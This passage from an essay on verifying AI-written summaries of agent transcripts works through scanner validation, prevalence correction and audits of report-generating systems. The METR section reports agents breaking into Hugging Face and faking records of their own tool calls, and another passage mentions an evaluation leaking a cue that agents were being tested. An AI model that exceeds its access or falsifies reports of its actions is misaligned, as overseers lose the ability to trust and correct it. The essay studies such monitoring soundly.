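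The researchers also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people, and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for containing broad generalisations (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain them, which is too strong because an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55%, which is still a large gap at 2.7 times the human rate.

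The newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so progress on other tasks doesn't guarantee progress on this one. But all the models date from early 2025 or before, and summarising a scientific paper differs from summarising a set of transcripts. A paper already contains a carefully worded conclusion that a model can copy, while a model summarising transcripts has to work out the right scope for its conclusions.

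The wording is especially important for rare failures. Manglik and colleagues reasonably tell their Orchestrator not to drop a hypothesis just because few runs show it, but the claim then has to include the number of runs. "The agent deleted files in 2 of 200 failures" should lead to a different decision from "the agent sometimes deletes files", even though both describe the same two runs.

### Losing the qualifiers

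A finding about a large corpus is usually summarised several times and gets shorter each time. The invented example below shows how a careful finding can become careless through changes that each look minor.

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Finding | In 9 of 40 sampled failures on hard tasks, the agent may have misread a truncated table |
| Section of the report | In 9 of 40 failures, the agent misread a truncated table |
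| Opening summary | The agent misreads truncated tables in nearly a quarter of failures |
| Engineer's ticket | Agent can't read long tables |

The second version drops the sampling, the restriction to hard tasks and the uncertainty. A reader of the third would reasonably assume that someone had checked every failure. The ticket also changes the fault. A truncated table is missing rows, so the agent may read complete tables well, and the tool that cuts them off may need fixing instead.

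Layers of summaries are risky even if each layer is fairly good, because each rewriting can drop qualifiers. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewriting preserves a given qualifier 80% of the time. The qualifier then has about a 51% chance of surviving three rewritings. A finding that needs three qualifiers has only about a 13% chance of keeping them all, assuming that they disappear independently.

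Multi-agent systems contain such layers by design. In the Insights Generator, an Investigator returns a summary of one or two sentences and puts p-values and similar results under additional observations. The Orchestrator receives a compact version and can open a separate file with the full evidence. In CC Subagents, a rival system built on the coding agent Claude Code, the coordinating model receives only short summaries from its helpers. Both arrangements limit how much detail the coordinating model has to read, but the coordinator in CC Subagents cannot restore a qualifier that a helper omitted.

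### Judges that resemble the writer

A team that can't check every claim may ask a language model to choose the better of two summaries. The model may favour text that resembles its own writing, so a team that uses Claude both to write and to judge summaries has reason to worry about this bias.

Manglik and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 both as their main judge and as the model behind all the main systems they compared, so they repeated the judging with GPT-5.4. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.99 on SpreadsheetBench, 0.95 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.77 on the professional tasks. Some individual results changed considerably. For example, reports by a single coding agent won 16.7% of their comparisons on SpreadsheetBench under Opus 4.6 and 35.4% under GPT-5.4.

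Another result counts against strong favouritism. When the Insights Generator ran on GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, Opus 4.6 preferred the resulting reports to those the system produced with Opus 4.6, in both reading orders and on all three benchmarks. Other features of the reports outweighed any bias Opus 4.6 has towards its own writing.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that the summaries are true, because two models may both rate long lists of findings and confident explanations highly. Shared mistakes seem more serious than shared preferences about style. If Opus 4.6 misreads a transcript while writing a report, it may misread it the same way when checking the claim. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* has a similar overlap, because GPT-5 extracts the final answers from its own output before scoring.

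### Auditing the Insights Generator

Manglik and colleagues also checked their reports against the transcripts. The first three rows of the table cover the reports' citations, quotations and figures. For the last row, Opus 4.6 checked the findings of all the systems in the comparison.

| Check | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does each cited run exist? | 951 of 951, on SpreadsheetBench and Humanity's Last Exam together | Whether the run shows the pattern |
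| Does each quotation appear word for word in the cited run? | 62.0% on SpreadsheetBench, 41.2% on Humanity's Last Exam | Whether the others are fair paraphrases |
| Do the figures match the recorded data? | Every figure that the data could settle | Figures that depend on a model's reading |
| Do up to three of the cited runs support the finding? | Fully for 81.5% of 254 findings on SpreadsheetBench and 82.0% of 278 on Humanity's Last Exam | The other cited runs, and the checker's own mistakes |

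The perfect score in the first row is an improvement over summaries with invented references, but it shows only that the cited runs exist. A report that cited 951 existing runs at random would score just as well. The result also depended on the budget. When Manglik and colleagues limited spending on the professional tasks to $10 a round, only 81.6% of the cited identifiers were real, so roughly 20 of the 112 or so citations in each report were to runs that did not exist. With no limit, they spent about $174 a round and 99.8% were real, or all but one or two of more than 600 citations.

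The quotations did much worse. The instructions required word-for-word quotations, but most of those from Humanity's Last Exam did not match. Manglik and colleagues treat the mismatches as paraphrases but acknowledge that their check can't confirm this. Some may differ only in spacing or a missing word, and some could come from a summary of the run. Others may be too different from the original to count as paraphrases, and the audit doesn't show how many.

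Even an exact quotation can mislead. An agent may write "I will skip the check for now" and then carry out the check three steps later. If a summariser quotes that line as evidence that the agent never verified its work, its conclusion is wrong, but a word-for-word check of the quotation won't catch the error.

The figures were the most reliable part of the reports. Manglik and colleagues recomputed every number that depended only on recorded data, such as verdicts, task types, tool calls and running times. Nearly all matched exactly, and the remaining rates matched to three decimal places. This fits the results from Oolong, because the Insights Generator counts recorded fields with code instead of having a model keep a tally. But many of the figures that matter most to engineers, such as the number of silent computation failures, require someone to interpret the runs.

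The support check comes closest to what a reader would want to know. In that check, 47 findings on SpreadsheetBench and 50 on Humanity's Last Exam lacked full support. If 82% of findings are fully supported and errors occur independently, a report with ten findings has only a 14% chance of having every finding fully supported. These rates combine reports from all the systems, so the Insights Generator's own rate could be higher or lower. Manglik and colleagues checked the Insights Generator's reports separately on the professional tasks, where Opus 4.6 rated 7 of 35 findings as not supported at all.

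These rates could be too optimistic. The checker read at most three of the runs cited for a finding. If a finding cites 20 runs and only 14 show the pattern, the checker has about a one-in-three chance of drawing three that do. Three supporting runs also can't establish that a pattern affects 60% of failures or causes them. Since Opus 4.6 both wrote and checked the main reports, the check may have missed errors that model tends to make. The checker could also have rejected good findings whose best evidence was in runs it didn't read, so Manglik and colleagues rightly avoid treating its ratings as the truth.

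### Why readers miss these errors

Someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to spot an unsupported claim. Manglik and colleagues showed this incidentally when they removed the findings the checker had rated unsupported from four reports on the professional tasks. They then had Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 compare both versions with other systems' reports. The win rates below are averages across the two judges.

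| Budget per round | Findings removed | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 of 7 | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| $25 | 2 of 9 | 42.5% | 20.0% |
| $50 | 3 of 9 | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| No limit | 1 of 10 | 91.7% | 83.3% |

The shortened report, which left out the unsupported findings, did worse every time. In direct comparisons, the judges preferred the version with those findings in 13 of 16 rounds. They had been told to penalise unsupported claims, but they saw only the reports and could not check the evidence, so an unsupported finding with numbers, quotations and a suggested repair will look to them like an extra contribution.

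The 16 rounds involve only four pairs of reports, so the exact strength of the judges' preference is uncertain. The checker may also have removed some true or useful findings, in which case the judges would have been right to prefer the reports that kept them. Still, a team that chooses its summariser by such comparisons is likely to pick the one that writes more findings, whether or not the evidence supports them.

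The scoring rubric has a related weakness. Manglik and colleagues built its reference list by pooling all the systems' findings and grouping those that describe the same thing. If two systems make the same false claim, it enters the list, and a report that repeats it can earn credit. The Insights Generator contributed to only 12 of the 50 items on the SpreadsheetBench list, so most came from other systems, but none came from an independent study of the transcripts.

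Expert ratings did not settle the matter either. Twelve professional software engineers rated 23 findings from two reports on SpreadsheetBench, one by the Insights Generator and one by CC Subagents. They scored each finding from 1 to 5 for correctness, depth, quality of evidence and usefulness. Unlike the judges in the comparisons, they had the transcripts. The averages were almost identical, at 4.25 for the Insights Generator and 4.22 for CC Subagents, though CC Subagents scored slightly higher on correctness.

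The engineers barely agreed with one another. Their *Krippendorff's alpha*, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, was 0.10. The average of all twelve ratings was more reliable, at 0.60. That figure implies that one engineer's rating has a reliability of about 0.11, and that a team would need roughly 32 engineers to reach 0.80. So when one colleague reads a finding and calls it convincing, that adds very little evidence.

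Even careful engineers could have produced the low alpha, because average ratings were above 4 and the findings may have been too similar in quality to rank consistently. The engineers also had a target of 5 to 10 minutes per finding, which is enough to open a few cited runs but not to confirm a claim about 140 failures by reading. Manglik and colleagues told them to search the transcripts with a coding assistant, so they often saw the evidence through another language model.

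### People overgeneralise too

Without a model, most engineers would read a handful of failed runs and form a theory, which has many of the same faults. Someone who finds a problem in 3 of 10 randomly chosen failures can only say that it probably affects between 7% and 65% of all failures. A problem that affects one failure in ten has a 35% chance of not appearing in a sample of ten.

In practice, the ten are seldom chosen at random. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at runs that reached a limit, produced tool errors or succeeded suspiciously quickly. This is a good way to find faults, but not to estimate how common they are. They warn that exploration alone doesn't provide rigorous evidence, and they recommend asking a model about transcripts to build intuition and propose hypotheses. By that standard, a model's first summary deserves about as much trust as an engineer's impression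 after an afternoon of reading.

Careful researchers also lose qualifiers when they summarise. The abstract of the Insights Generator paper reports a gain of 30.4 percentage points for experts who used the Generator's reports, but doesn't name the benchmark. The gain was on SpreadsheetBench, and on the professional tasks it was only about 1 point. The abstract also describes "consistent and stable gains" for coding agents, but on the professional tasks, the agent version selected by validation tests solved 28 of 144 tasks, while the unmodified agent averaged 30.8. The full paper gives all of these numbers, but the abstract alone leaves a better impression than they justify.

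People did much better than models in Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison. But an evaluator can put the same question to a model about every run, which is an advantage with a large corpus. A person reading 300 transcripts at 20 minutes each would need 100 hours, and would probably apply a category differently by the end. A model's yes-or-no answers for all 300 may contain errors, but a colleague can see and challenge each one.

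Bertsch and colleagues used this advantage to investigate why DeepSeek-R1 did so badly on Oolong. They read some of its transcripts and chose several behaviours to look for. GPT-5.6 Luna then answered a yes-or-no question about each behaviour for 2,400 randomly selected transcripts. DeepSeek-R1 had given no answer in 56.3% of them and had debated whether the task was possible in 26.6%. People checked a small subset and agreed with 85% to 96% of the labels, depending on the question. These percentages are much better founded than any conclusions the researchers could have drawn from their first reading, or from asking GPT-5.6 Luna an open question about patterns.

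Models can also help find faults that people have overlooked. Dubois and colleagues describe such a fault in AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages contained the full path of the evaluation's files, including the word "benchmark", which gave agents a clue that they were being tested. Nobody noticed until Meng and colleagues, who developed a tool that uses language models to search transcripts, reported it. A text search can now show exactly which runs contained the clue, but not whether it changed what the agents did.

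## Checking a summary's claims against the runs

Suppose a summary of 1,000 runs contains the claim "In 15% of runs, the agent reports a check that it never carried out." The summary cites six runs and quotes a line from each. A team can test the claim in five ways, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

| Check | Cost | False claim it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited runs exist? | A lookup in code | Invented references |
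| Do the quotations match? | A text search, plus a look at the near misses | Invented or altered quotations |
| Do the cited runs show the pattern when read in full? | About 20 minutes per run for a person | Invented patterns; quotations out of context |
| Do uncited runs show it as well? | The same, for perhaps 20 more runs | Wrong claims about where the pattern occurs |
| Does a recount give the stated share? | A scanner and a hand-labelled sample | Wrong prevalence |

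In the first check, the few lines of code that look up identifiers can also confirm that the cited runs belong to the set the claim is about, such as failed runs, and count how many tasks they come from. If all six runs attempted the same task, the pattern may be specific to that task.

When checking a quotation, the code should ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and quotation marks. If it can't find the quotation in the cited run, it should search the other runs, because a match elsewhere suggests a wrong citation rather than an invented quotation. It should also report which part of the run the matching text comes from. "All checks passed" is good evidence in a tool's output, but in the agent's closing message it may be the false report that the claim describes.

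A claim that fails either of these checks is unsupported, but it could still be true, since summarisers sometimes cite the wrong runs for a real pattern. The team can ask for new citations and repeat the checks.

### Reading the cited runs, and some others

Before opening the runs, the reader needs a rule for what counts as an example of the summary's claim. If the claim is that agents report checks they never ran, the rule might be "The agent states that it ran or inspected something, and no earlier step did so." The reader then has to read the whole transcript, because the agent may have run the check 40 steps before reporting it.

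It helps to have someone try to refute each finding. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) is a company's report on its own agent, which takes food and drink orders in conversation. Reviewers raised 147 suspected problems in one batch, and a verifier instructed to refute them examined each one. The process confirmed 85 and rejected 22 as mistakes by the reviewers or the automated judge. So at least 15% of the findings that had looked convincing to one reader were wrong.

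The team should also read uncited runs, ideally shuffled with the cited ones so that the reader doesn't know which are which. Uncited runs can contradict the claim by showing the pattern where it supposedly doesn't occur, or by lacking it where it supposedly does. The sample should include short tasks if the claim is that the pattern occurs only on long ones, and passing runs if the claim is that the pattern causes failures.

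A random sample of 20 runs can refute a claim that something happened in a large share of runs, but it can't confirm one. If the true share were 15%, the chance of finding no examples in the sample would be only 4%, so finding none would be a good reason to doubt the summary. But if the true share were 7%, that chance would still be only 23%, so distinguishing 7% from 15% requires a recount.

### Turning the claim into a scanner

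A query is enough to check a claim that recorded data can settle, such as how many runs called Python. To check the invented claim, a language model has to read every run and answer the same question about each.

Dubois and colleagues recommend that the prompt for such a scanner make clear that the model's job is to grade a transcript, because their own scanner sometimes carried on with the security task it was meant to assess. They also recommend having the model explain its reasoning before it gives a label. The rubric should include examples that do and don't count. Everything that defines a category should be in the rubric, not elsewhere in the prompt, so that human raters can work from the same definition as the model.

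The next step is to compare the scanner's labels with human ones. Precision (*P*) shows how far to trust the scanner's flags, and recall (*R*), or *sensitivity*, is the share of real cases it finds. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Correcting a count also requires the *specificity*, which is the share of runs without the pattern that the scanner leaves unflagged.

If few runs show the pattern, a random sample will contain too few examples to measure recall. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend a *stratified* sample, which takes a set number of runs from each important group: passes and failures, each of the scanner's labels, and cases where the scanner was unsure. The sample must include runs that the scanner did not flag, because someone who reads only flagged runs can measure precision but can't find the cases the scanner missed.

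Raters should ideally label the runs without seeing the scanner's output or knowing what result the researcher expects. The human reference labels in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) were instead a reconciled version of an AI agent's output, so the paper treats the 95.9% precision it reports for the agent's labels as an upper bound.

Blind reviewers can disagree with many of the labels that an automatic pipeline assigns. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a pipeline that labelled agents' turns in business conversations as "grounded" or "ungrounded". Two reviewers who couldn't see the labels checked 60 turns of each kind. Both confirmed all 60 "grounded" labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the 60 "ungrounded" labels and the other only 30. The sample left out turns that the pipeline had marked as disputed, so it did not include the hardest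 cases.

Blind raters can still miss things in long transcripts. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found that their scanners caught some real faults that human reviewers would have struggled to find unaided. A reasonable compromise is to label every run blind first, then reread the runs where rater and scanner disagree with the scanner's explanation at hand, and report both sets of results.

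### The refusal example

Dubois and colleagues, for example, replaced their keyword search with a four-category refusal scanner. On 400 validation samples, the scanner had an F1 of 0.998 for whether the agent refused at all, and it chose the correct category 99.0% of the time.

These scores are hard to interpret because Dubois and colleagues first say that the validated model was GPT-5, then give the scores as Sonnet 4's. One of the names may be a slip, but the difference matters because they advise validating a scanner again whenever its model changes. The sample size is also unclear. They describe the validation set as 25% of their dataset, but 400 would be 32% of the 1,247 transcripts they say they collected.

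The researcher alone assigned the labels, reasoning that refusal is relatively objective. That is a fair reason to use one rater, but the rater still needs to label blind, and the paper doesn't mention any blinding.

The more serious problem is that the researchers widened "indirect refusal" to include abandoned tasks after seeing these results. The 0.998 is therefore the score for a scanner with a narrower definition than the final one. They ran the revised scanner on the validation set again and saw an improvement, but they give no new score. A new score would also have been somewhat inflated, because they based the revision on the same runs.

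The example is meant to show an ordinary workflow, but a team that revises its rubric after validation needs to label a fresh sample before it reports a score.

Mohl and colleagues followed this rule more closely. They built four scanners for faults in benchmarks, such as leaked answers and broken tools, and finalised them before testing. People then graded 742 test transcripts. The scanners' performance varied substantially between benchmarks, types of fault and scanner models, so a good score on one corpus is weak evidence of how well a scanner will do on another. The graders could see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

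### Correcting the count

A scanner's count is usually wrong even when the scanner is fairly good. Suppose the scanner for unperformed checks has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and flags 150 of the 1,000 runs. This matches the summary's 15% but doesn't confirm it, because the scanner also flags 10% of the runs that don't show the pattern, and those far outnumber the runs that do.

The standard correction is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from epidemiology:

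true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

It is the earlier formula for confused causes, solved for the true share. Here it gives

(0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.70 ≈ 0.071

or about 71 runs, less than half of what the summary claimed. The table shows where the others come from.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the pattern | 57 | 14 | 71 |
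| Does not show it | 93 | 836 | 929 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Only 57 of the 150 flagged runs (38%) were flagged correctly, so an engineer who opens a few to see what the agent does will mostly be reading false alarms.

The correction doesn't always change much. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security weaknesses in add-on skills for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills, with 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity. The corrected share was 26.5%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Even so, these rates imply that about one in six flagged skills had no weakness.

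### How uncertain the corrected count is

For uncommon patterns, the result depends heavily on the specificity, as simulations in *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) also show. In the example, a specificity of 92% would give 97 runs, 88% would give 44, and 85% would give none. Raising or lowering the sensitivity by 10 points would only change the result to about 63 or 83.

This matters because the team has to estimate the specificity from a sample. If the scanner was right about 90 of 100 sampled runs without the pattern, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%, and the corrected count anywhere from zero to about 120, before allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity. The report should give this range, because "71 runs" alone sounds much more precise than it is.

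One way to calculate a range is to simulate the process many times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for an AI judge that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper make a similar point. Each of its 10,000 rounds draws a new sample of papers, draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and applies the formula again. The middle 95% of the results is the range. For agent runs, the team should redraw tasks instead of individual runs, because runs of the same task are not independent.

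The formula is also unstable when the scanner is inaccurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the interval can widen sharply when the denominator is small. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes simulated judges with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity. The denominator for these judges is 0.2, so a 2-point error in the flagged share becomes a 10-point error in the estimate.

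Another method starts from the human labels and uses the scanner only to adjust them. Suppose people label 100 random runs and find the pattern in 8, while the scanner flags 17 of the same 100. The scanner flags only 15% of the whole corpus, so the sample probably has a slightly higher share of suspicious runs than the corpus. Subtracting the 2-point difference from the human figure of 8% gives an estimate of 6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refined version, *PPI++*, which multiplies the adjustment by a weight chosen to reduce the variance. When the scanner is poor, this weight should be small, so the estimate depends mainly on the human labels.

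### Using a stratified sample correctly

A stratified sample gives misleading error rates if the team treats it as a random one. Suppose the team labels 50 of the 150 flagged runs and finds the pattern in 19, then labels 50 of the 850 unflagged runs and finds it in 1. The sample contains 20 real cases, and the scanner flagged 19 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 95%.

But each flagged run in the sample stands for 3 runs in the corpus, while each unflagged one stands for 17. The corpus should therefore contain about 57 real cases among the flagged runs and 17 among the unflagged ones, which makes the sensitivity 57/74, or 77%. Specificity changes even more, from an apparent 61% to 90%.

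By the weighted figures, about 74 runs show the pattern, which also answers the original question. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give the same number with these rates, so it adds nothing when the labelled sample comes from the corpus under study. It is mainly useful when the error rates come from elsewhere, and then the team has to assume that those rates hold for this corpus. Because Mohl and colleagues' scanners varied so much between benchmarks, labelling a new sample is safer.

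The error rates may also differ between failing and passing runs. Suppose a scanner flags 20% of the failures and 12% of the passes. If its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90% in both groups, the corrected shares are 14% and 3%, a wider gap than in the raw shares. But if messy failed runs trigger more false alarms, so that specificity among failures is only 82%, both corrected shares are about 3% and the whole raw difference comes from the scanner's errors. Comparing the two groups therefore requires enough labels in each.

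### Very rare patterns and empty results

If only 10 of 10,000 runs show a pattern, a scanner with 99% specificity will produce about 100 false alarms, and no formula can recover a useful count. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) faced this problem with police crash reports that mention a pregnancy. It used a broad search to find candidate reports, then had a model classify them. About 78% of the candidates were real, so the correction worked well within that group. A team looking for deleted user files could start by searching for every command that can delete something. The corrected count will still leave out any case the first search missed.

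The correction also fails when the scanner flags fewer runs than its false alarms alone should produce, because the formula then gives a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero, which is sensible, but a negative share may equally mean that the error rates are wrong for this corpus.

A scanner that flags nothing can be especially misleading. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic gate that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, not to the judge's assessment of the agent's behaviour. The judge had recorded many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the order or its confirmation, but 113 of them ended up under "brand voice" because the rubric had no better category. Reading the judge's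 notes would have revealed this sooner than any statistical correction.

Reading a random sample of unflagged runs tests directly for misses, but finding none doesn't rule them out. If a fraction *r* of the unflagged runs show the pattern, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. So if the team reads 100 randomly chosen unflagged runs and finds no misses, up to about 3% of the unflagged runs could still show the pattern.

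In the example, 3% of 850 is about 26 runs. With 57 real cases among the flagged runs, the scanner could be missing almost a third of all cases even though the team found no misses. The same rule applies to the 60 "grounded" turns that the blind reviewers confirmed. If those turns were a random sample, up to 5% (about 900) of the pipeline's 18,106 "grounded" labels could be wrong.

The rule assumes that the reader notices every case. Mohl and colleagues allow for misses by also dividing by the sensitivity, which is the share of faults caught. They estimate that to rule out a fault rate above 5%, a team needs about 75 transcripts with no faults found if people catch 80% of faults, or about 120 if a scanner catches 50%. Their calculation also assumes that the transcripts are independent, so 120 transcripts from ten runs of each of 12 tasks would not be enough.

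### What Docent and Inspect Scout make checkable

Two tools keep records that make these checks easier. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, produces reports that cite the runs behind each claim. Its analysis follows a plan made up of query steps and reading steps. A query step filters or counts recorded data and gives the same answer every time. A reading step sends each row of a query's results to a language model with a fixed prompt.

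Transluce says that users can see the inputs, prompts and outputs of every step. Suppose a reader sees in a report that 23% of runs contain a fault. The plan might show that the first step selected 100 runs from a much larger collection, that a model read those 100 one at a time, and that another model call grouped its answers. The reader would then know that the 23% refers to the sample, and could open any of the 100 answers.

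Each step in a plan can cite only what it received directly. If the final step received short summaries, its citations lead to those summaries, and the reader has to go back through the plan to reach the transcripts. Teams can require their own approval before a reading step runs, or they can turn on automatic approval, as Transluce's sample instructions do, in which case a plan may run before anyone has looked at it.

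Docent also stores the results of each step and reuses them if nothing in the step has changed. Users can therefore extend an analysis without repeating the earlier steps, but getting the same result from a second run is no evidence that the model would read the transcripts the same way again.

Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs built with UK AISI, is more useful for validating a scanner. According to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, Scout links each explanation to the relevant messages, records the scanner's version, and compares the results with human labels. Its summary screen shows balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. The invented scanner would score 85% on this measure, even though 62% of its flags are wrong. The detailed view also shows precision, which is the figure to check before relying on individual flags.

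Users can add labels while reading a transcript or while viewing the scanner's results. Meridian Labs calls the second way natural, and it is convenient for improving a scanner, but the labeller has already seen the scanner's answer. Labels for the final validation should therefore come from the transcript view.

Both tools can show that a model answered "yes" for a particular run and which messages it cited. Someone still has to decide whether those messages justify the answer, and whether the question matches what the summary claims. For example, a scanner that detects when the agent did not run the tests can't confirm a summary's claim that the agent lied about running them.

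### How METR checked its readings

In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR had to rely on models for a much larger job when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol analysed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and wrote well over a thousand pages.

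The investigators read selected passages themselves and spot-checked the analysis agents' work where they could. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that they tried to check the most important claims by hand. They also asked the agents to present their evidence clearly enough for a person to judge the argument.

The strongest checks compared the analysis with facts the investigators could establish separately. For example, the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the agents helped build a method for estimating them. METR hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from those around it, with a median error of about 12 seconds. Known times tend to occur close together, so this test barely measures accuracy across long gaps. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

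To check whether any transcripts were missing, METR had an analysis agent look for the origin of 100 random messages that the OpenAI agents had sent one another. The analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. METR also merged two categories of messages because the classifier could not reliably tell them apart.

It was harder to check what the agents had intended or whether they had been deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, but METR's account of its methods gives no precision or recall for these searches. At least one early search for deception missed agents faking records of their own tool calls. After the investigators came across examples, they added a search for tampering, which found at least 96 cases.

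Other mistakes went unnoticed for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A second review by a model did not always help. METR thought one analysis agent had played down a deceptive act, but another agent that reviewed the same episode suggested the first agent's account might have been too harsh.

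## Testing the summariser on data whose patterns are known

Checking each claim in a summary won't reveal a common fault that the summariser missed, or how many differences it would report between two sets of runs that don't differ. To measure either, a team needs runs whose patterns it already knows, which it can create by planting patterns or by shuffling the pass and fail verdicts. It can also repeat the summary, with the same model or another, to see which findings depend on the particular analysis.

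### Planting patterns

The most realistic way to plant a pattern in agent runs is to introduce a fault that produces it. A team might cut off a tool's output after 50 rows in 20% of the runs, remove a Python library in 5%, and put a wrong date in the instructions in 1%. It then has the summariser analyse the transcripts without telling it about the changes, and compares the report with a record of them. The main measures are the share of planted faults that appear in the report and the error in each stated prevalence. A decoy is also useful, such as a different folder name in half of the runs that has no effect on the agent's work. If the report lists the folder name as a cause of failure, the summariser is inventing causes.

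Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, developed a test like this for tools that look for blind spots in image classifiers. A blind spot is a recognisable group of images that a classifier often gets wrong, such as zebras with people. The researchers trained classifiers to detect squares in simple drawings, but deliberately mislabelled the training images in certain groups, for example every drawing with both a square and a circle. They then had four tools search for those groups, and calculated

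discovery rate = planted blind spots found / all planted blind spots

false discovery rate = reported groups that match no planted blind spot / all reported groups

A reported group matches a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images belong to that blind spot. A blind spot counts as found if the matching groups together cover at least 80% of it. Calculating the false discovery rate requires a complete list of blind spots, because otherwise finding a real blind spot that the testers didn't know about would count as a false discovery. Plumb and colleagues had such a list for the drawings, which they generated from a few known features, but not for a second test with photographs.

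| Tool | Discovery rate, drawings | False discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot (the researchers' own) | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The false discovery rates understate the tools' errors. They leave out the classifiers for which a tool found nothing, and they count only as many of a tool's top-ranked groups as it needed to make its discoveries.

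The tools did worse when a classifier had two or three blind spots instead of one, often because they merged several blind spots into a single group. Summarisers may well make the same mistake, so a team should plant several patterns at once.

### Recovering topics and trends

Anthropic ran an early test of this kind on Clio, its system for grouping users' conversations by topic. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) generated 19,476 synthetic chats by dividing broad categories into narrower ones and writing a chat for each. Clio built its own clusters from the chats and assigned them to the broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

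This is a good result for topics, but the test had no passing and failing runs to compare, so it doesn't show that Clio could find out why an agent fails. Synthetic chats written to fit one category are also unusually tidy. Tamkin and colleagues reviewed summaries of 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the mistakes were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. Agent transcripts are often long and can contain several faults.

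Sahu, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *InsightBench*, planted trends in business data instead. Their benchmark has 100 synthetic tables of 500 rows each, with 475 insights to find, such as a steady increase in the time it takes to resolve incidents. An agent explores each table and writes its own list of insights. An LLM judge, Llama 3 70B, then scores how well each one matches each planted insight, and the final score is

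score = average, over planted insights, of the best match among the agent's insights

The score does not penalise invented insights. The researchers' own agent, AgentPoirot, produces 15 insights per table, while a table has fewer than five planted insights on average. It could therefore add ten false insights to each report without lowering its score.

The most useful result is that the agent scored higher when its goal was more specific. Using GPT-4o, AgentPoirot scored 0.60 with a goal written for each table, such as analysing the imbalance in incidents across categories, but only 0.40 with the generic goal of finding interesting trends. The specific goals included hints about where to look. Engineers often ask for "notable patterns" because they don't know where to look, so a test with planted patterns should use the same open question they will use in practice.

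Sahu and colleagues also included a small test for false positives. They varied the slope of the planted increase in one table from −0.1 to 0.9, and no model reported the increase when the slope was below 0.1. They conclude that the agent produced no false positives, but the score only measures whether the agent reported that particular increase. The agent could have invented other trends without affecting the result.

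### Finding the questions a model gets wrong

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, worked with errors that models had really made. They first had to establish that there were patterns to find. They used 4,900 school maths problems from MathCAMPS, which labels each problem with one of 49 teaching standards, and the maths and health questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that labels its questions by subject. For each labelled group, they calculated

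coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group counted as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the group's questions wrong. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one such group, which contained 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which contained 37.6%. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo's known failure patterns were two of the health subjects and all five maths subjects.

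The researchers then tested four ways to recover these patterns, all using GPT-4o to write the descriptions. "Direct" gives GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions in one prompt. D5, the system by Zhong and colleagues, compares these with the correctly answered ones. IntegrAI and Mapper Graphs first group the questions by their embeddings. A judge model, o3-mini, rated how well the descriptions matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The table gives the average rating of the best match for each pattern.

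| Questions and model (number of known patterns) | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o (1) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | not run |
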